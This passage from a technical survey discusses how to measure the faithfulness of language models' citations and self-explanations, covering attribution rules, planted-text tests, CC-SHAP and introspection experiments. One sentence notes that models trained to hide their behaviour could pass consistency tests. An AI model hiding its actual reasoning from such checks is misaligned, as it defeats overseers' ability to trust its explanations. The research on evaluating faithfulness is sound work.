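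Chuang and colleagues started from a model that others had trained to cite, which had an F1 of 73.8. Sampling ten sets of citations for each statement and keeping the one with the highest reward raised this to 77.5. Training on the results and then sampling again raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o judged only support, so these figures show that a reward based on removal leads to citations that support the statements better, but not that the citations are more faithful.

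### Planted text

Wallat and colleagues worry that models attach citations after the fact. An experimenter could test for this in a different way, by planting the answer in an unrelated document and checking whether the model cites that document. In the bridge example, this could mean adding "The council has ordered the bridge to close on Monday" to S7, the history of the paintwork.

Under leave-one-out, citing the planted sentence, S7, seems unfaithful because the model already answered "yes" before it was added. S7 is a fourth copy of the council's order, so removing it changes nothing and it scores 0. But S2, S3 and S4, the three original reports, also score 0, so citing any of them would be equally unfaithful by that rule. Shapley gives S7 and the three reports 6 each, and Banzhaf gives them 3 each.

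The model may also have taken the order from S7, since the planted sentence changed the context. The test can show that a model cites whatever matches its answer, but not which copy the answer came from. The experimenter also needs a control run without the planted sentence, to measure how often the model cites S7 anyway.

A planting test is easier to interpret if nothing else in the prompt supports the planted answer. The studies above all plant their suggestions, hints and words in this way. Each is the only removable item, so a change in the answer is evidence of influence under every rule.

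### No comparison of rules on the same self-explanations

No published study appears to have scored the same self-explanations against more than one of the three rules. The MExGen experiments scored models' lists of segments with a single measure of damage, and used the rules only to produce other lists for comparison.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same models and examples, including CC-SHAP and a counterfactual test that inserts words into a text. An explanation fails the counterfactual test if the insertion changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the inserted words. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA 2-7B passed this test more often than any other model, 65 per cent of the time, but had the lowest CC-SHAP score, −0.11. Across the eleven models, the correlation between the two results was about −0.1.

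However, the two tests differ in more than the rule. The counterfactual test checks what the explanation mentions, while CC-SHAP checks what influenced the explanation. A model also passes the counterfactual test whenever its answer stays the same. GPT-2, a much weaker model, mostly ignored edits to its input, and got scores at or near 0 or 100 per cent on the tests of step-by-step reasoning. The disagreement therefore shows that how faithful a model appears depends on the test, but it doesn't show how much of this comes from the choice between leave-one-out and Shapley.

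Comparing the three rules directly would take little compute. With six documents, 64 runs give the payoff of every subset, which is enough to calculate the leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores. An experimenter could then check the same self-explanations against each set of scores, including some contexts with copies of a document and others in which the answer needs two documents.

### Consistency and inner reasoning

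Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. A model could use one set of internal mechanisms to answer and another to explain, and its outputs might still agree. They mention models trained to hide their behaviour as a possible example. They conclude that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and that researchers have to look inside the model.

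How much this objection matters depends on what the self-explanation claims. "Without your suggestion, I would have answered differently" is a claim about outputs, so we can test it directly by running the model without the suggestion. How the model arrived at the claim doesn't affect whether it is true. Zhou and colleagues limit themselves to claims of this kind and don't conclude that their models can observe their own reasoning.

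To measure how much an outsider could guess, they also trained a program to predict influence from the question and the suggestion alone, using answers that adopted the suggestion. It ranked an influential case above a non-influential one 78 per cent of the time, and 87 per cent when it was also given the model's "RELIED ON" line. When it was told whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 91 per cent without the line, and adding the line raised this by only 3 points. The trained model's reports are useful to someone who doesn't know the right answer, but most of their content could come from general knowledge about which questions are hard.

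The objection is stronger against claims about process, such as "I took this from S2 and not from S3". No scoring rule can test such a claim, because two models can read different copies and still have identical payoffs, as the case of copies showed.

Experiments can also test models' reports about their own internal processes. Li and colleagues gave a model the text "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its internal activity with activity recorded when it processed "Rome is the capital of". They then trained models to predict whether the output would change, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right about the original model 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a trained Llama model and 5 per cent for untrained Qwen3-8B.

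Li and colleagues interpret the trained copy's advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings, though similarity between the models may explain some of that advantage. In a related task, where models described the kind of text that activates a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier Llama-3-8B (77.0 out of 100) did about as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B itself (76.2). The predictions also concern the effect of a specified intervention, and none of the tasks asked a model which of several documents it had used.
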